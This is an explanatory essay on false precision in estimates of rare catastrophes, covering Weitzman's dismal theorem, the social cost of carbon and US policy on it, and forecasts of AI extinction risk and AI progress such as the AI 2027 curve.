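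The expected value of an extra dollar in the future is finite only if the probability of disasters falls faster than the value of a dollar rises as people get poorer. This holds for a bell curve of known width, but nobody knows the width for climate change. When we have to estimate it from a limited number of observations, extremes become more likely than the bell curve implies, and the distribution has a "fat tail", in which the probability of worse outcomes falls slowly. Suppose y is the logarithm of future consumption relative to today's, and η measures how quickly a dollar becomes more valuable as consumption falls. Moving from y = −10 to y = −20 might make an outcome 16 times less likely, but with η at 2 it makes a dollar nearly 500 million times as valuable, so the expected value is infinite. More ordinary data doesn't solve this, because it contains almost no observations of disasters.

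A society can't give up an infinite amount, so Weitzman set a minimum level of consumption, which he derived from the value people place on avoiding the end of civilization. This makes the answer finite but dependent on a quantity nobody can measure. If the chance of a life-ending catastrophe is 0.5% and avoiding it is worth 1,000 times annual consumption, society should be willing to pay up to 83% of its consumption to remove the risk. If avoiding it is worth 100 times annual consumption, roughly the usual figure for an individual life, the same formulas give 33%. Weitzman thought this value could be estimated to within a factor of ten at best, and called anything finer "false precision".

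He also admitted that his temperature estimates were "unbelievably crude". He assumed a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, based on 22 published studies and some rough adjustments. He thought the uncertainty was a reason for more caution, and that economists who left out the extremes should have to justify doing so.

### Nordhaus's reply

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) agreed that Weitzman had made an important point about choosing probability distributions, but concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. Weitzman answered within weeks, and Nordhaus (2010) then developed his objections in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*.

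Nordhaus argued that if zero consumption is infinitely bad, a society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however unlikely it is to hit, which no society would do. He preferred to treat ruin as extremely bad but not infinitely bad. He also objected to Weitzman's method of averaging the upper limits of the 22 studies. If one study has 10 observations and another has 10,000, averaging their upper limits gives a figure more than fifteen times too high, because the small study counts as much as the large one. Nordhaus used 400,000 years of data from Antarctic ice to put an upper bound of about 12°C on the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide.

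Nordhaus also tested how fat the tail is. In a simplified version of the theorem, the total is infinite only if η is greater than 1 + k, where a lower k means more extreme economic disasters. He estimated k from falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and his estimates ranged from about 2.3 to 4.5. With k at 3, η would have to be above 4, whereas Weitzman had used an η of 2. Nordhaus concluded that nobody had yet found evidence of a tail fat enough to make the total infinite.

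His data are a doubtful guide to the worst cases, though, because a country that collapsed in those years could still trade with the rest of the world and receive aid, and no country could in a planetary disaster. His simplified version also puts the fat tail on consumption, while Weitzman puts it on the logarithm of consumption, where any positive η produces an infinite total. So the two men disagreed about the model's structure as well as the value of k.

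The exchange clarified which assumptions the theorem needs, but neither man gave up his main conclusion. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the particular mathematics, so refuting the mathematics would not have changed his mind about climate change.

### What experts think the published figures leave out

In *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon* (2024), Moore, Drupp and colleagues collected 1,823 estimates of this cost from 147 studies published between 2000 and 2020. The median was $39 a ton and the mean was $132, because a minority of estimates were very high. They then surveyed the researchers who wrote those studies. About 83% of those who answered thought the true figure was higher than the published ones. In the 48 complete responses, experts put the average published estimate at $60 and their own best estimate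 at $142.

The experts attributed about two-thirds of that difference to model structure. For example, most models assumed that climate damage does not slow later economic growth, and that people can replace lost natural goods with things they buy. Moore and colleagues therefore trained a machine-learning model on the published estimates and used it to predict what the estimates would have been with the model structures and discount rates that experts prefer. The predictions averaged $283, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of $32 to $874.

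The $283 average is less reliable than it looks, and the wide range represents the evidence better. The average is twice what the experts estimated, and a different statistical method gave $633. Few published models combine several of the structural changes, so the calculation had little evidence about how they interact.

Their analysis also qualifies Pindyck's claim that the discount rate matters so much that the choice of model is "almost a distraction". Discounting was the largest single cause of variation among published estimates, but discounting and the parameters of the damage function together accounted for only about 35% of the variation they could explain. Most of the rest came from differences in model structure. Pindyck was comparing similarly structured models, so he had less reason to notice how much structure matters.

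### How American governments set the number

For years American agencies did not count the benefits of cutting carbon dioxide. In 2008 a federal appeals court sent a fuel-economy rule back to the government. According to the National Academies, which advise the government on science, the court ruled that it was "arbitrary and capricious" not to give those benefits a money value. In 2009 the Obama administration set up a working group to produce a common figure. Lisa Friedman of the *New York Times* gives the values that later administrations used, in dollars of different years.

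| Administration | Dollars per ton | Main choices behind the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Obama | 42 | Damage worldwide |
| Trump, first term | Under 5 | Damage in the United States only, higher discount rates |
| Biden | 190 | Damage worldwide, newer models, lower discount rate |
| Trump, since May 2025 | None | Agencies told not to put a money value on emissions |

GAO, which audits the government for Congress, compared the first two methods at the same 3% discount rate. The figure for emissions in 2020 was $50 when the government counted damage worldwide and $7 when it counted only damage at home. The lower figure reflected the government's decision not to count harm to foreigners rather than any change in climate science, but a reader who saw only the two figures could easily have mistaken it for a new estimate of the damage.

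The rise to $190 had a better scientific basis, since the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had improved its treatment of the climate and of uncertainty. It also used a discount rate closer to what specialists recommend. Still, the older official figures now look too certain. The working group's 2021 interim estimates gave a 75% probability that the cost was $52 or less, while Moore and colleagues' distribution gives that only about 10%.

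The present policy comes from *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, a memo by the acting head of the White House's regulatory office (Clark, 2025). Clark told agencies that even if they have to measure greenhouse gas emissions, they should not put a monetary value on the effects, because the uncertainties are "too great" and dollar figures "would simply mislead the American public". He expected agencies to need such calculations rarely, if ever.

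This sounds like Pindyck, but he wanted a simpler estimate that included catastrophe. Weitzman thought greater uncertainty about disasters justified more caution. If an agency compares a rule's costs in dollars with climate benefits that haven't been assigned a dollar value, it will tend to treat the benefits as zero. Clark's list of uncertainties includes whether human emissions are changing the climate, which climate scientists consider settled.

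The government went further in February 2026, when the EPA revoked its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which had been the legal basis for regulating emissions from vehicles. Jones (2026) reports in *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* that a challenge by Massachusetts, California and others was still before the courts on 19 November.

### Are extinction probabilities too unreliable for policy?

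In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued similarly against using estimates of extinction from AI. They argue that a government can justify acting on a probability that comes from the frequency of similar events, as with car accidents, or from a well-tested theory, as with asteroids. AI extinction has no comparable past cases and no such theory, so estimates of it rest on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a government should restrict what people do because of some forecasters' guesses.

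A good forecasting record doesn't show that a forecaster can estimate small probabilities precisely. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a hundred possible disasters a 1% chance, another gives each a 0.01% chance, and none of them happens. Their Brier scores differ by only 0.0001, although one estimate is a hundred times the other. If the disasters were independent and each really had a 1% chance, there would still be a 37% chance that none would happen.

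The best reply is that a government that refuses to state a probability still acts as if it had one. Suppose a rule would cost $10 billion and reduce the chance of extinction by a tenth. If the government values each of 340 million American lives at $10 million, the rule is worth its cost whenever the chance of extinction is above about 0.003%. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive acts as if the chance is lower than that. The court made much the same objection in 2008 to leaving carbon dioxide out of the fuel-economy calculation.

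This calculation shows that the decision depends on the probability of extinction, but it doesn't make anyone's estimate of that probability reliable. The decision also depends on how much the rule would reduce the risk. If the rule reduced it by only one part in ten thousand, the threshold would rise to about 2.9%. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament, at 0.38%, would reject the rule, and the median AI expert, at 3%, would barely accept it. Nobody has good evidence about the effect of such a rule either, so the calculation could be falsely precise even with a careful estimate of extinction risk.

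Another reply is that a probability doesn't have to indicate how much evidence supports it. We give heads a 50% chance for both a fair coin and a bent coin we have never tossed, although a few tosses could change our estimate only for the bent one. Forecasters can report both an estimate and how easily new evidence might change it. But headlines usually include only the estimate, and that is the use Narayanan and Kapoor worry about.

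If, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, nobody can estimate the probability of extinction from AI well enough to guide policy, officials can't assume that it is negligible either. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, including very low ones. Protecting AI companies' systems from theft, for example, would be useful even if AI could never cause extinction. This approach doesn't settle whether to adopt expensive measures that are worthwhile only if the risk is high.

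### The curve behind *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, came with a model of when AI would be able to do the work of the best human programmers. One version extended the trend in the length of software tasks that AI could complete, measured by how long they take a person. In some simulations this length doubled at a steady pace, and in others each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

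In a long technical critique published in June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal argued that the forecasters had given too little justification for the accelerating curve, that the curve fitted past data badly, and that a graph they had used to promote the forecast did not show the curve from their model.

A simplified example shows why the shape matters. Suppose AI can now do tasks that take a person one hour, and the first doubling of that length takes six months.

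| Time from now | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 16 hours | 29 hours |
| 4 years | 256 hours | About 40,000 hours |
| 5 years | 1,024 hours | Infinite |

After two years the curves differ by less than a factor of two, which is hard to detect in noisy data. After four years, the accelerating curve reaches tasks of about twenty working years, while the other reaches tasks of about six working weeks. The accelerating curve becomes infinite after 6/0.1 = 60 months, whatever the starting point.

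The forecast therefore depends surprisingly little on what AI can do today. With the accelerating curve, AI reaches tasks of 2,000 hours, about a working year, in 41 months. If AI could do only one-minute tasks today, sixty times shorter than the original starting point, it would get there in 50 months. That is a delay of nine months, compared with almost three years under steady doubling. Titotal also raised this problem, which is a good reason to distrust a forecast that seems to rest on careful measurements of current systems.

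Eli Lifland, a co-author, accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model, but defended the idea of acceleration. An AI that can do tasks of any length has an infinite score on this measure. If such an AI is ever to exist, the score must at some point grow faster than steady doubling allows. This is a fair argument for acceleration at some stage, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration starts or why each doubling should take exactly 10% less time.

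In December 2025 the authors' group published a new model, which put the full automation of coding about three years later than the original had. They attributed the change mostly to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before that point, so it is unclear how much the critique changed their minds. Publishing the original model let an outsider find mistakes that nobody could have found if the forecast had been only a date. It also moved the dispute to the shape of a curve, which the thousands of simulations behind the original forecast could not settle. Pindyck had made the same point about random draws in climate models.

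### When 241 models agree

Close agreement can also make an estimate look more precise than it is. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models for the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their answers averaged 10.2%, and the middle 90% ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question in 2023, their median was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, but the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%.

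If the models were independent experts, the usual formula would give a 95% confidence interval of about 9.6% to 10.8% for their average. But developers trained them in similar ways on much of the same writing, including published surveys of experts. If half of the variance in each model's error came from such shared causes, the 241 answers would carry about as much information as two independent opinions. Kauk thinks it unlikely that the models judged independently, and notes that 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources.

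Newer models' estimates were closer together than older models' estimates, but no higher. Estimates did rise with model price, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Perhaps more capable models' estimates reflect information about their own abilities, but Kauk's data can't show this, and price is only a rough guide to capability. Longer reasoning hardly changed the models' best estimates, though it raised the upper end of their ranges.

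The researchers' estimates range from 0 to 70%, which reflects how little is settled more accurately than agreement among chatbots does. Someone who asks three chatbots and gets 10% each time could mistake that agreement for confirmation.

### Ways to limit false precision

The American working group tried to address this by publishing a range. Its 2016 estimates for a ton emitted in 2020 ran from about $15 to $150, and it stressed that agencies should use the whole range, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University. People mostly quoted a single central figure anyway. A range also needs to cover more than one kind of model. The group's three models left out many of the structures that Moore and colleagues included, so its range missed most of the higher costs.

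Running several model structures is therefore more useful than drawing more random values for one of them. A climate modeller can report the damage with both T² and T³, and an AI forecaster can show the steady and accelerating curves side by side without averaging them into one date. Moore and colleagues similarly reported both their $633 and $283 figures, although only the $283 is in the abstract.

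Sensitivity tests, which change one input at a time, show which inputs most affect a model's answer. Changing the value of civilization in Weitzman's example moves the acceptable sacrifice from 33% to 83% of consumption. Changing the starting point of the accelerating curve hardly moves the date, so better measurements of today's AI would not improve the forecast much.

Modellers should also say which inputs are guesses and which are moral or political choices. Weitzman did this with his temperature probabilities. If the first Trump administration had printed "$7, counting only harm to Americans" next to "$50, counting harm to everyone", readers would have known that the lower figure reflected a decision about whose harm to count.

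These practices make the answer less tidy, but officials can still use it. With a range of $32 to $874, a measure that cuts carbon dioxide for $20 a ton is worth doing at either end of the range, and one that costs $1,000 a ton is hard to justify on climate grounds alone. Officials need to argue about the inputs only for measures whose costs fall within the range.
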